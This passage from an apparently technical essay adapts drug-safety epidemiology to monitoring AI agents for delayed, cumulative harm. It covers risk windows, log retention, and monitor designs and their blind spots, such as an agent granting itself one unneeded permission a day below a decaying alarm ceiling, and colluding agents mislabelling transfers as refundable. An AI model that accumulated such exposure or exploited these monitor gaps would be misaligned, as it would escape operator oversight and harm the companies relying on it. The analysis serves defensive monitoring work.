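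How long past doses continue to affect risk varies widely between drugs. In a study of falls among people taking the sleeping pill flurazepam, doses older than 10 days had no effect. For glucocorticoids, a group of anti-inflammatory drugs, recent doses had the largest effect on the risk of serious infection, but doses from up to two and a half years earlier still contributed. *Predicted 25-hydroxyvitamin D over the adult lifetime*, a study of vitamin D and ovarian cancer, excluded the most recent two years of exposure and included exposure from up to 62 years earlier. Weights can also be negative, meaning that a dose of that age is associated with a lower risk.

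In an early version of the method, from 2006, researchers fixed the weights in advance from how quickly the body clears the drug. Marie-Pierre Sylvestre and Michal Abrahamowicz showed in 2009 how to estimate them from patient records instead. They build the weight curve from a few smooth, overlapping curves called cubic B-splines, $B_1, B_2, \dots$, each with an unknown height $\theta_j$:

$$w(a) = \sum_j \theta_j B_j(a), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{WCE}(u) = \sum_j \theta_j \left[\sum_{t \le u} B_j(u-t)\,X(t)\right].$$

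The records contain everything inside the square brackets, which leaves only a few heights to estimate. A Cox regression, a standard method for studying the time until an event, finds the heights that best explain which patients fell ill and when.

Researchers repeat this for several look-back windows and compare the results using a score that rewards a good fit and penalises extra complexity. *Impact of time-varying cumulative bevacizumab exposures on survival*, a study of a drug for bowel cancer, compared windows of 120, 365 and 730 days. Sometimes the scores are too close to decide, so researchers use clinical judgement to choose.

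Kelly and colleagues found that estimated weights fitted the data better than conventional measures of exposure in 10 of 11 studies and equally well in the other. The method's developers co-wrote more than half of the studies that used it, so there is less independent evidence than that count suggests. In the two studies that fixed the weights in advance, the weighted model fitted worse than conventional ones. Agent monitors could have the same problem, because their designers usually choose a decay rate without any data on harm. Most operators have seen too few harms to estimate a curve, so they will have to work out its rough shape from how the harm comes about.

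### One unneeded permission a day

Suppose an agent that manages a company's cloud accounts gives itself one permission a day that it doesn't need. A monitor scores each action from 0 to 1, and each of these requests gets 0.1, because one extra permission rarely matters. After 100 days, anyone who takes over the agent can use 100 permissions that it should never have had. The table compares four ways of combining the scores:

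| Method | Day 10 | Day 100 | Day 365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum over the last 30 days | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Sum in which scores halve every 30 days | 0.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Full sum | 1.0 | 10.0 | 36.5 |

The moving average stays at 0.1 because every value in it is 0.1. An alarm set at 5 would go off on day 50 with the full sum and never with the other three.

The fading sum looks like a sensible compromise, but it has a ceiling. If each day adds $r$ and the monitor multiplies the old total by $\lambda$ every day, the total approaches

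$$\frac{r}{1-\lambda}.$$

Halving every 30 days corresponds to $\lambda \approx 0.977$, so the ceiling is about 4.4. If an agent's daily exposure stays below $A(1-\lambda)$, which is 0.114 here, an alarm set at level $A$ will never go off, however large the agent's total exposure becomes.

Agent monitors commonly use such methods. *DreamGuard*'s longer-term score is a moving average. *FinHarness* (2026), a monitor for finance agents, keeps a session total that decays over time and uses the last five scores to choose between a cheap judge and a more capable one. Both designs suit an attack that unfolds over a few steps, but neither would add up the daily permissions.

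The full sum can also grow large from harmless actions. If the agent takes 50 of them a day, and each scores 0.01 because the scorer never gives exactly zero, they add 10 to the total in 20 days. It's better to count the risky quantity itself, here the number of unneeded permissions, and to keep a separate total for each kind of exposure.

A full sum is also slow to react to a burst. If the agent takes ten unneeded permissions within an hour, the sum rises by only 1.0 (and the moving average still doesn't change). A second total over the past day, with an alarm at 0.5, would flag the burst at the fifth permission. Keeping both totals adds almost no overhead.

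### When old exposure should expire

If an administrator revokes 90 of the 100 permissions, the full sum still stands at 10 although the agent holds only ten of them. Exposure should therefore leave the total when the danger ends, which often has nothing to do with its age:

| Exposure | Effect over time | When it should stop counting |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts of a web service | Strongest straight away | Once the service has run normally for a while |
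| Unneeded permissions | Constant | When someone revokes them |
| Free trials that turn into paid contracts | Begins after the trial | When someone cancels them |
| Customer records sent outside the company | Constant, or growing as the records spread | Never |

A total that fades with time suits only the restarts. A monitor also shouldn't directly copy the weights of a medical study. With the free trials, those weights would count a trial signed yesterday as zero because it costs nothing yet, so the agent could sign up for any number of them. To decide whether to allow one more action, the monitor has to count each commitment in full from the moment the agent makes it. Doctors do the same with doxorubicin, adding each infusion to the total on the day they give it, though the heart may not fail for years.

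### Fifty purchasing agents and one budget

If several agents can add to the same harm, they need a shared total of their exposure. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a company with 50 purchasing agents. Each handles one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can buy. The company accepts up to $250,000 in unrecoverable losses per trading day. When a supplier's prices jump, every agent has good reason to buy at once.

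The company can recover 75% of an order's value on average, so it loses $5,000 on a $20,000 order. Monitors that checked each purchase separately approved all of them, and losses exceeded the company's $250,000 limit in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the limit. With ten agents, the same checks had kept the company within its limit. Losses were 9.7 times the limit with 200 agents and 48 times the limit, or about $12 million, with 1,000 agents. Some increase was inevitable because the limit stayed the same as the number of agents grew, but none of the single-purchase checks detected it.

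Mohammadi instead proposes one account for the whole company. Before an order goes through, software outside the agents calculates a charge equal to the loss that the order has a 95% chance of staying below. In the simulation, this is 52% of the order's value. The software refuses any order whose charge would take the account's balance above $250,000. Otherwise, it adds the charge before the purchase, so two agents can't both use the last of the $250,000, and removes it if the order isn't completed.

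A $20,000 order therefore uses $10,400 of the budget, which has room for 24 of them. Together they lose about $120,000 on average, or 48% of the limit, which matches the simulation's average. None of the 300 runs with the shared budget exceeded the limit, so by the rule of three the true rate of exceeding it in this simulation is below about 1%. The shared budget also made it harder to evade the limit by splitting orders. Checks on single purchases let through a $1.5 million transfer in small pieces, whereas the shared budget let through $459,000 of it.

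The drawback is lost business. The budget let through all the routine purchases before the price jump but only 14% of those during the rush. Once the agents had spent it, even routine orders had to wait for the next budget period. Letting an authority approve a limited number of extra orders restored 93% of the later work and added $75,000 of exposure, which the company had knowingly accepted. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) applies a budget to a single agent's workflow and responds more mildly when a step doesn't fit, by generating a different action and checking that one against the remaining budget.

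The account has to record commitments because the delayed harms in question take weeks or months to appear. If a company instead let the agents buy freely and stopped them all once actual losses reached $250,000, the stop would usually come after the agents had finished. In the simulation, stopping on actual losses worked almost perfectly when losses were visible at once, with a final loss of 1.03 times the limit. But when losses became visible 50 time steps late, which was as long as the whole rush lasted, the final loss was 2.2 times the limit, hardly better than the 2.4 with no shared control.

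### What each action should cost

The shared budget works well only if its charges are accurate. When Mohammadi halved them, losses exceeded the limit in 32% of runs. Quadrupling them let through only 5% of the proposed purchases by value. Charges that are too high are the safer error because people quickly notice blocked work, but they get no warning that charges are too low until the losses occur.

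Agents can also distort the exposure count by mislabelling their actions. When colluding agents passed off final transfers as refundable, 77% of runs exceeded the limit. The proposed remedy is for the software to determine each action's type from the tool and the request, and to count any action it can't identify at the highest exposure rate that might apply.

The problem is harder when the event that makes every agent buy also makes the goods hard to return. The average recovery might then fall from 75% to 25%. A $20,000 order would lose $15,000, more than its charge of $10,400, and 24 such orders would lose $360,000 while the account showed a balance within budget. This happened in 59% of the simulated runs. Raising the charges after the rush had begun helped only if the software reacted almost immediately. With a delay of five time steps, 39% of runs still went over budget, and with a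 delay of ten, raising them made no difference.

Such common causes are probably frequent. Mohammadi examined 38,452 recorded agent runs from two public benchmarks and found that one planted instruction led to the same outside action in 84% of the affected runs on average. Agents built on the same model and reading the same documents tend to make the same mistake together, so adding up their risks as if they were independent gives too low a total.

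How to weigh such linked risks is still an open problem, though financial exposure is easier to measure than other kinds. Doctors can set a limit for doxorubicin because studies have measured how often heart failure occurs at each total dose. Nobody has comparable data for permissions or disclosed documents. Their risk may also rise faster as the total grows, as it does for doxorubicin, in which case a fixed risk score per action would be too low near the limit.

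The length of the budget period also matters. In one test, 72% of the orders in a purchasing campaign spread over three periods went through because the budget refilled each period. A single longer-term budget either blocked nearly everything or had no effect. An operator worried about both sudden bursts and slow campaigns therefore needs a short-period budget to limit the bursts and a long-period one to limit the campaigns.

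### Harm per step and harm per run

Dividing a total by the number of steps loses the benefit of counting, because later harmless steps lower the result. If an agent leaks a file once in a 40-step run, 2.5% of its steps are harmful. Another 40 harmless steps would halve that figure, but the file would still have been leaked.

Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *G-CARB*, measured the size of this effect using 984 recorded runs of each of two small language models on the AgentDojo benchmark. They first calibrated a monitor to keep the average share of harmful steps below a chosen limit:

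| Model | Limit | Harmful steps | Runs with harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3 | 10% | 4.4% | 22.5% |

The monitor met its limit in both cases, yet the share of runs with harm was the same as with no monitor at all.

Yu and colleagues then calibrated the monitor on whole runs. A ledger records whether any of five kinds of harm has occurred, and a harmful run stays harmful even if the agent repairs the damage later. For each possible threshold, they replay $n$ recorded runs and count how many include harm before the monitor would have stopped them. They choose the most permissive threshold for which

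$$\frac{1 + \text{number of harmful runs}}{n+1} \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of harmful runs. The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next run is harmful. With 492 recorded runs and $\alpha = 5\%$, at most 23 may include harm. If future runs resemble the recorded ones, the average risk then stays below 5%.

With this limit, harm fell to 3.5% of runs for Qwen2.5 and 4.1% for Qwen3. But the monitor interrupted nearly every Qwen3 run, so that agent finished almost nothing by itself. The guarantee covers only the harms on the list, and the ledger could miss a leak if the agent paraphrased the private text.

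The ledger never removes entries, which is right for a leak but would be wrong for the permissions. An operator should keep separate records of harm that has happened and exposure that someone can still reverse.

The "G" in G-CARB stands for a graph that links earlier records to the proposed action. For example, it might link a private certificate to a note that quotes it, and then to an e-mail containing the note. The monitor scores only the linked records. In artificial tests with many near-misses, it stopped no harmless runs, while a monitor that used the full history stopped a third of them because unrelated private files raised the score. On AgentDojo, however, an equally large random selection of records worked about as well, so the benefit there came from shortening the history, not from the links.

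### When a number isn't enough

Adding up exposure will not detect some risks, because they depend on how pieces of information are combined. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 pairs of office tasks. Both tasks in a pair end with the same action, which breaks a policy in one and is harmless in the other. In one pair, the last action is submitting a form for a marketing partner about a shop's most loyal customers. The harmless form contains only group statistics. The harmful one combines customers' purchase histories with details that identify them, although the agent is allowed to use each field on its own.

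A checker that received only the last action and the policies detected 9% of the violations. A second checker first worked out the state of the task, such as what the document now contained, who would receive it and whether anyone had approved it. It detected 96% of the violations and correctly passed 94% of the harmless versions. The gap is partly because Cong and colleagues wrote the cases so that the last action would look harmless. The second checker also received the agent's history, approval records and data labels.

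Still, the history alone wasn't enough. A rule-based monitor that read the earlier steps without working out their combined effect left 92% of these violations unresolved. GuardAgent, which uses a language model to reason about the trajectory, left 39%. The monitor should therefore keep an explicit record of relevant facts, such as "this draft contains customer names", and update it after every step. The second checker took about 0.4 seconds per action, which is fast enough to run before anything leaves the company.

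### Limits that rise after every warning

*RATION* keeps separate totals for tool calls, for calls that change data or contact outsiders, and for the amount of text processed. Its behavioural thresholds start at levels that 95% of past runs of similar tasks stayed within, and rise by half after each intervention.

Suppose the threshold for changes starts at 20. The monitor will hold a call at about 20 changes, then at 30, 45, 68 and 101. It holds ten calls in the first 1,000 changes, and the eleventh at about 1,150. After each hold, the agent may propose the same action again if it still considers it necessary, so the threshold interrupts slow accumulation less and less often and never limits the total.

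The daily permissions wouldn't trigger even a reminder if each day's work counted as a new task, because the totals reset with each task. If unneeded permissions were already common in past runs, they would also count as normal under the thresholds.

Limits that come directly from the user's request, such as "send at most three e-mails", stay fixed. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks with hidden malicious instructions, adding fixed limits on totals reduced successful attacks from 22.4% to 9.1%. The rising thresholds, which the developers added last, reduced them from 5.9% to 1.4%, but the agent completed fewer tasks under attack (57.3% instead of 63.6%). On a set of telecom tasks, the rising thresholds didn't change the attack rate.

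These tests involve attacks within a single task, where a sudden burst of calls is a useful warning. They provide no evidence about exposure that builds up over months. For that, an operator could keep the rising thresholds as reminders and add a fixed ceiling that carries over between tasks and that only a person can raise. The operator might check the cloud agent more closely once it holds 20 unneeded permissions and block it from adding more at 50, much as doctors examine the heart more often above 300 mg/m² and stop the drug at the lifetime limit.

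## Choosing how long to follow up after an action

Measuring how often an agent's permissions or disclosures lead to harm requires deciding how long after an action a harm still counts as its possible result. Drug safety researchers call this period the risk window. The follow-up window has to cover the whole risk window, and usually some time after it for comparison.

### Induction and latency

The latency of a harm, from the action to the moment someone can observe it, has two parts. For diseases, the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman called them the induction period, which lasts until the disease begins, and the latent period, which lasts from then until someone detects it. A cell might take ten years to turn cancerous, and the tumour might then grow for five more before a doctor finds it. Better scans can shorten only the latent period.

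An agent might leave behind an account with overly broad permissions that an intruder finds three months later, and the company might take another two months to notice the intrusion. Checking the login records more often could cut that two-month delay to a day, but the intrusion would still happen three months after the agent left the account behind. A one-month follow-up window would therefore miss it however good the checks were.

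Researchers can rarely observe when a disease began, so they usually have to work with the two parts together. Rothman advised trying a range of plausible periods and seeing how much the result depends on the choice. *In search of induction and latency periods* applied this advice to the past addresses of people with bladder cancer. *Latency analysis in occupational epidemiology* (Checkoway, Pearce and colleagues, 1990) describes two simple ways to allow for a delay. The first ignores the most recent exposure, such as the last ten years. The second counts only exposure within a certain period, such as 10 to 20 years before the diagnosis. Both methods weight past doses by how long ago they occurred, with every weight either zero or one.

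### From two weeks to two decades

In 1998 US regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Within a year, doctors had reported vaccinated infants with intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one section of the bowel slides into the next. There was roughly one excess case for every 10,000 vaccinated infants, and most of these cases occurred 3 to 14 days after the first dose. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

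The harm from diethylstilbestrol (DES) took about two decades to appear. From the 1940s, American doctors prescribed this synthetic hormone to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, Arthur Herbst and colleagues described eight patients aged 15 to 22 with a vaginal cancer that doctors had almost never seen in young women. Seven of their mothers had taken DES while pregnant, compared with none of the mothers of 32 healthy young women. Following the mothers for twenty years wouldn't have revealed this harm, because it affected their daughters. Similarly, following up only with an AI agent's user can miss harm to someone else, such as a customer whose data the agent sent to a supplier.

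Regulators decide in advance how long to follow up patients after gene therapy, based on how long the treatment can still cause harm. Some treatments permanently insert a gene into the DNA of a patient's cells, where it can switch on a neighbouring gene that causes cancer. Several children in a French trial developed leukaemia about two and a half to six years after such a treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration now recommends 15 years of follow-up for treatments that insert genes this way, and up to five years for a common type whose genes mostly stay separate from the patient's DNA.

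The same reasoning applies to agents, and it often gives a window that ends with an event instead of after a set number of days. Suppose an agent edits a setting that a server reads only when it starts. If the server restarts twice a year, a 30-day window will usually end before the edit takes effect, so the window should run until shortly after the next restart.

### What a wrong window costs

Suppose a drug multiplies the risk of some event by $R$ for $d$ days and has no effect after that. In a window of $W$ days, where $W$ is at least $d$, the average risk ratio is

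$$1 + (R-1)\,\frac{d}{W}.$$

A tenfold risk that lasts 14 days appears as tenfold in a 14-day window, but averages only $1 + 9 \times 14/365 \approx 1.35$ times the baseline over a year. A three-day window would also show a tenfold risk, but would include only $3/14$ of the excess cases, about a fifth, if they are evenly spread over the 14 days.

The table uses a group of patients in which one case occurs every ten days for unrelated reasons:

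| Window | Unrelated cases | All cases, on average | Risk ratio | Excess cases caught | Chance of so many cases without any effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.3 | 3 | 10 | 21% | 0.4% |
| 14 days | 1.4 | 14 | 10 | 100% | Less than one in a billion |
| 365 days | 36.5 | 49 | 1.35 | 100% | 3% |

The year-long window includes all of the roughly 13 excess cases, but it gives the weakest evidence because the number of unrelated cases can easily vary by six or more from year to year.

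Being wrong by a factor of two is much less serious. A 28-day window would give a ratio of 5.5 and include every excess case, while a 7-day window would give a ratio of 10 and include half of them. Either ratio would be convincing here. When the duration is uncertain, it's probably better to make the window somewhat too long.

A follow-up window that is longer than necessary causes fewer problems when the event is rare anyway. Herbst and colleagues could connect a cancer with DES, a drug taken two decades earlier, because almost no young women had this cancer without it. Payments to companies that don't exist are similarly rare, so an operator can watch for them for years after an agent's action with few false leads. Customers cancel contracts every day for many reasons, so a year-long window would make it hard to pick out the few cancellations that an agent had caused.

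### Rofecoxib and the 18-month claim

Merck introduced the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in 1999 and withdrew it in September 2004, after more than 80 million people had taken it. The withdrawal followed a trial called APPROVe, which randomly assigned 2,586 people to rofecoxib or a placebo to test whether three years of the drug would prevent growths in the bowel. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported that 46 patients in the rofecoxib group and 26 in the placebo group had confirmed heart attacks, strokes or other events involving blood clots. Allowing for time in the study, the risk was 1.92 times as high with rofecoxib.

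They also reported that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months, which implied that shorter treatment was safe. According to CBS News, Steven Nissen, a cardiologist and critic of the study, said that this supposed delay was a key part of the legal defence in the liability cases.

The 18 months came from looking at the curves after the trial had ended. Bresalier and colleagues supported the claim with a test of whether the risk ratio changed over time. In such a test, the ratio at time $t$ is

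$$\ln \text{HR}(t) = \beta + \gamma\, g(t),$$

where HR is the hazard ratio (the ratio of the two groups' risks at that moment) and $g$ is a function of time chosen in advance. If the ratio is constant, $\gamma$ is zero. The plan for the analysis specified the logarithm of time, $g(t) = \ln t$, but the published result used $g(t) = t$. With the logarithm, the step from month 1 to month 2 is as large as the step from month 18 to month 36. With plain time, the second step is 18 times as large, so the two versions look for different patterns of change.

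The test gave a p-value of 0.01 with plain time and 0.07 with the planned logarithm of time, which is above the usual limit of 0.05 for statistical significance. In June 2006, the *New England Journal of Medicine* published a correction that removed the statements about 18 months from the paper (quoted in Errors and Omissions, *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine*, 2006). Physician's First Watch (2006), a news service from the journal's publisher, cited its statistical consultant's view that the data didn't show a shorter course to be safe. Merck still maintained that the risk rose only after 18 months.

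The correction also didn't prove that the risk began at once. A p-value of 0.07 is weak evidence that the ratio changed over time, but it doesn't show that the ratio was constant. Even the original p-value of 0.01 wouldn't have shown that the change came at month 18.

The cut-off after treatment was probably a bigger problem than the test. The 2005 analysis counted events only until 14 days after a patient's last dose. Rofecoxib has a half-life of about 17 hours, so hardly any of it is left in the body after two weeks. But damage to blood vessels may last longer than the drug does, and could cause events after the cut-off.

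It also affected the two groups differently. By the end, 32% of the rofecoxib group had stopped treatment early, compared with 25% of the placebo group. High blood pressure led 25 patients on rofecoxib and 7 on placebo to stop. Suppose the drug raised a patient's blood pressure, she stopped taking it in month 5, and she had a stroke in month 7. The analysis would have left out her stroke. If many patients like her dropped out, the remaining patients were those who tolerated the drug best, and the early months would have looked safer than they were. According to HealthDay, the biostatistician Stephen Lagakos warned that these dropouts may have biased the curves. Nissen wrote that the curves in a later report on the trial began to diverge within four to six months.

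*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the trial's final analysis, removed the cut-off. John Baron and colleagues tried to follow every patient for at least a year after treatment and obtained data for 84%. By then, 59 people in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group had had a heart attack or stroke or had died of a related or unknown cause. The hazard ratio was 1.79 and didn't change substantially over time. The results fit a risk that rises early and lasts about a year after the last dose, but Baron and colleagues cautioned, in a passage quoted by MDedge, that the numbers were too small to determine in detail when the increased risk began or ended.

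An agent's operator makes the same mistake by ending follow-up when a task ends or when someone switches the agent off. People switch off the most visibly troublesome agents first, so ending follow-up at that point misses later harms from the riskiest agents.

### Comparing each case with itself

People who take a painkiller for years are older and less healthy than people who don't, so they would have more heart attacks even if the drug were harmless. The self-controlled case series, which the statistician Paddy Farrington introduced in 1995 for vaccine studies, avoids this problem by comparing each person with themselves. It uses only people who had the event being studied and tests whether those events fell inside the risk window more often than chance would predict.

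Suppose we observe someone for $T$ days, of which $r$ are in the risk window. Their usual daily risk is $\lambda$, and exposure multiplies it by $\rho$. If they had one event, the probability that it fell in the risk window is

$$\frac{\lambda \rho\, r}{\lambda \rho\, r + \lambda (T-r)} = \frac{\rho\, r}{\rho\, r + (T-r)}.$$

The usual risk $\lambda$ cancels out, and so does the effect of anything about the person that stays the same, such as their genes or a chronic illness. In the example with 49 cases in a year, 14 fell in the 14-day window and 35 in the other 351 days, so the estimated risk ratio is $(14/14) / (35/351) \approx 10$. This estimate doesn't require a comparison group of similar people who hadn't taken the drug.

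The method assumes that the event doesn't change later exposure, which is false if doctors don't give a second dose to a child who had a bowel obstruction after the first. It also assumes that the event doesn't cut the observation short, so deaths need special treatment. Researchers have to adjust for risks that change with age or season.

A related method, the case-crossover design, looks only backward from the event. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) applied it to about 3,200 British patients who had taken rofecoxib and then had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure. The study compared the three months before the event with up to four earlier three-month periods from the same patient, leaving a three-month gap in between. Patients had used rofecoxib in 42% of the periods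 just before an event and in 29% of the earlier ones. After adjustment for age, the risk was 1.83 times as high with the drug.

Six-month windows gave the same ratio, and one-month windows gave 1.46. Moslemzadeh and colleagues suggest that the short windows misclassified some patients. This could happen when someone takes tablets later than the prescription date implies, so a short window needs accurate dates.

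The association was already significant in the data from rofecoxib's first two years on the British market, three years before its withdrawal. A conventional comparison with other patients needed three years of data to detect it. But the two-year ratio of 3.94 is probably too high. Prescriptions were rising, so a patient would have been more likely to be taking rofecoxib in any later period even if the drug had been harmless. The conventional comparison also provides evidence against an 18-month delay. Current users had 1.05 times the risk of past users in their first month of continuous use and 1.28 times the risk between the third and sixth months. The confidence intervals overlap, so it's unclear exactly when the risk rises.

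Operators can use the same approach for agents. If an agent changes settings on hundreds of servers, operators can compare each server's outages in the week after a change with those in its other weeks. This keeps old, unreliable servers from distorting the result. However, agents often act because something is already wrong. If an agent restarts a failing server and it crashes an hour later, the restart may appear to have caused the crash. Operators should therefore also count outages in the days before each action. If outages were already unusually frequent, the agent was probably responding to a problem, not causing it. Operators also need to account for servers where someone barred the agent after an outage, because the outage then affected whether the agent could act there later.

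### Testing many windows without fooling yourself

Often nobody knows the right window in advance. Trying several windows and reporting the most striking one is a mistake, because one may look suspicious by chance. With 20 independent windows and a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

A scan statistic makes the search part of the test. Suppose there are $C$ cases in the whole follow-up, $c$ of them in a particular window, and chance alone would put $E$ there. When $c$ is greater than $E$, the window's score is

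$$c \ln\frac{c}{E} + (C-c)\ln\frac{C-c}{C-E}.$$

In the example with 49 cases, the first 3 days score 3.5, the first 14 days 17.7 and the first 30 days 11.9. A program calculates the score for every window and keeps the highest. It then scatters the 49 cases at random over the year, finds the highest score again, and repeats this thousands of times. If 1% of the random versions score at least as high as the real data's maximum, the p-value is 0.01, which accounts for all the windows tried.

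The APPROVe analysis didn't do this for its 18 months. It also tested something slightly different, whether the ratio changed at all, and did so after the curves had suggested where the change was. The window that scores highest in a scan does so partly by chance, so the ratio inside it is usually somewhat too high. An operator who finds a suspicious window should write down its start and end, then test it on later actions.

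### A harm that shows when the AI is off

Some harms affect the people who work with an AI system and become visible only when they have to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor moves a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics now use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The AI was then on or off depending on the date, so the 19 very experienced doctors still did some examinations without it. The study compared examinations without AI from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations under the new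 arrangement. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove it.

Even if the fall is real, it may not reflect a loss of skill. The centres did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795 in the first, because Poland had suspended its screening programme and they took more patients from the waiting list. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the UK's Science Media Centre that the extra workload alone could have lowered detection. He also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they might only have changed their habits. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal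 variation and a different mix of patients as possible explanations.

The examinations with AI are another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the 28.4% in the earlier period, although randomised trials had found that AI raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average. This drop could be chance. But if detection fell both with and without AI, a simple explanation would be something that affected all examinations, such as a change in workload or patients.

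Operators need a measurement from before the agent was introduced, because harm can look like benefit in a comparison made only afterward. In the examinations after AI was introduced, detection was 22.4% without AI and 25.3% with it. The doctors had already been working with AI for weeks by then. If that exposure made their unaided work worse, the decline widened the gap and made AI look more helpful than it was.

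Longer studies haven't confirmed the decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. They counted patients with at least one growth of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
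| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment, neither group differed significantly between the first and last phases. But we can't rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) followed one centre for three years and also found no decline in performance in examinations done without AI.

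The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weak. But all three studies could look for one only because doctors kept doing some work without AI or went back to it. A company that gives every refund request to an agent will have no such cases. If it wants to know whether its staff could still handle the requests, it has to give them a random share both before and after it introduces the agent, and keep doing so for longer than three months.

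### When the model is gone before the harm appears

Suppose version A of an agent handles a company's contracts from January to March, version B from April to June, and version C from July. Version A writes a faulty price clause into its contracts, and each contract leads to a wrong invoice five months later. The complaints arrive from June to August, when versions B and C are in use. An analyst who sorts complaints by the date they arrive will blame the wrong versions and may roll back to version A.

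Operators should therefore group harms by the date of the action and the version that took it. They also have to compare versions over equal follow-up periods. Suppose version A's contracts have led to 12 complaints after a year and version B's to 3 after two months. Operators should compare version B's 3 complaints with the number version A had after its first two months, because version B's lower total doesn't necessarily mean it is better.

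Follow-up of a version's actions continues after the version is replaced, just as APPROVe's researchers followed patients after Merck had withdrawn the drug. The faulty clauses are still in force. But by the time of the first complaint, the provider may have retired version A, so nobody can run it again to find out why it wrote the clause. The explanation then has to come from whatever the operator recorded when version A wrote it.

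For each action, that record should contain:

- an identifier, the time, and the tool and object involved, such as a contract number
- the versions of the model, its instructions and the monitor
- what the monitor decided and who approved the action
- the state of the object before the change, or a reference to a copy.

The identifier also belongs on whatever the action produces. When a vaccinated child falls ill, doctors can look up the vaccine's batch number in the child's medical record. A contract written by an agent can carry the action's identifier in the same way, so that someone who finds a faulty clause years later can look up the action that produced it. The daughters of women who took DES had no such record, so researchers had to ask the mothers what they remembered taking.

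### How long to keep the logs

The EU AI Act requires providers and users of "high-risk" systems to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. According to the law firm Cooley, an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in areas such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Many agents, including most coding agents, don't fall into either group.

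Keeping logs for six months is too short for many delayed harms. The contractor who received a confidential budget began to overcharge the company after four months. If the finance department takes three more months to notice, the log of the e-mail may already be gone. Logs have to last long enough for the harm to occur and for people to notice, report and investigate it. A duty to report incidents doesn't help much if the logs needed to trace an incident to the action that caused it have been deleted.

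Suppose half of an agent's delayed harms become visible within ten months, and that of those still hidden, the same share surfaces each month. An operator who keeps logs for $K$ months can then trace a share of

$$1 - 2^{-K/10}$$

of them, ignoring the time for the investigation. That is 34% with six months of logs, 56% with twelve and 81% with twenty-four. The other harms don't appear in the statistics as unsolved cases, because nobody knows that an agent caused them. With six months of logs, every harm that an operator manages to trace will have appeared within six months, and it will look as though that was long enough. To find out, the operator needs to keep at least some logs for much longer.

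Privacy is the main argument against keeping everything. An agent's full trajectory can contain customers' letters, medical details and sometimes passwords, and each extra month of stored data gives an intruder more to steal. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also lets organisations keep personal data only as long as they need it for a stated purpose, and the possibility that an unknown harm might appear one day is a weak reason to store every message for ten years.

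Operators can resolve most of this conflict by storing the record of an action separately from its contents. Tracing a harm usually requires knowing, for example, that version A of an agent changed contract 4711 on 3 March, but not the full text of every document it read that day. Such a record might take 300 bytes. An agent with 200,000 tasks a day and eight actions per task would produce about 175 gigabytes of records a year, which is cheap to store. Operators could delete the full contents after six months, or whenever the legal minimum ends, except for a small random sample and any trajectory under investigation. Without the contents, an investigator can still find out what an agent did and how often, but may not be able to tell why.

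Operators can also keep a deleted document's fingerprint, a short code calculated from its text. If a leaked file turns up two years later, they can use the fingerprint to check whether the file is identical to the one the agent sent. This fails if anyone has changed even one character. Fingerprints also give little protection to short entries such as phone numbers, because an intruder can calculate the fingerprint of every possible number and look for a match.

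Replacing names with codes reduces the damage of a theft as long as the list matching codes to names is stored separately. But someone must be able to use that list to warn the people affected, so the GDPR still treats the records as personal data. Their deletion date should therefore depend on how long the action could still cause harm. The operator can delete the record of an unneeded permission some time after someone revokes it, once any earlier intrusion would have been discovered. If an action sent customer records outside the company, the danger may never end, so the operator has to choose a date and accept that it won't be able to trace later harms.

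## Detecting slow harm across many users and deployments

Good records let an operator trace a harm back to an action, but only after someone suspects that an agent caused it, and sometimes nobody does. Each of the wrongly refused €8 refunds looks like an ordinary mistake, even to an auditor who reads the trajectory, until someone compares many cases. Drug regulators make such comparisons using spontaneous reports of suspected reactions. The same calculations work for incident reports about agents, but people are least likely to report harms that appear late.

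### From single reports to a ratio

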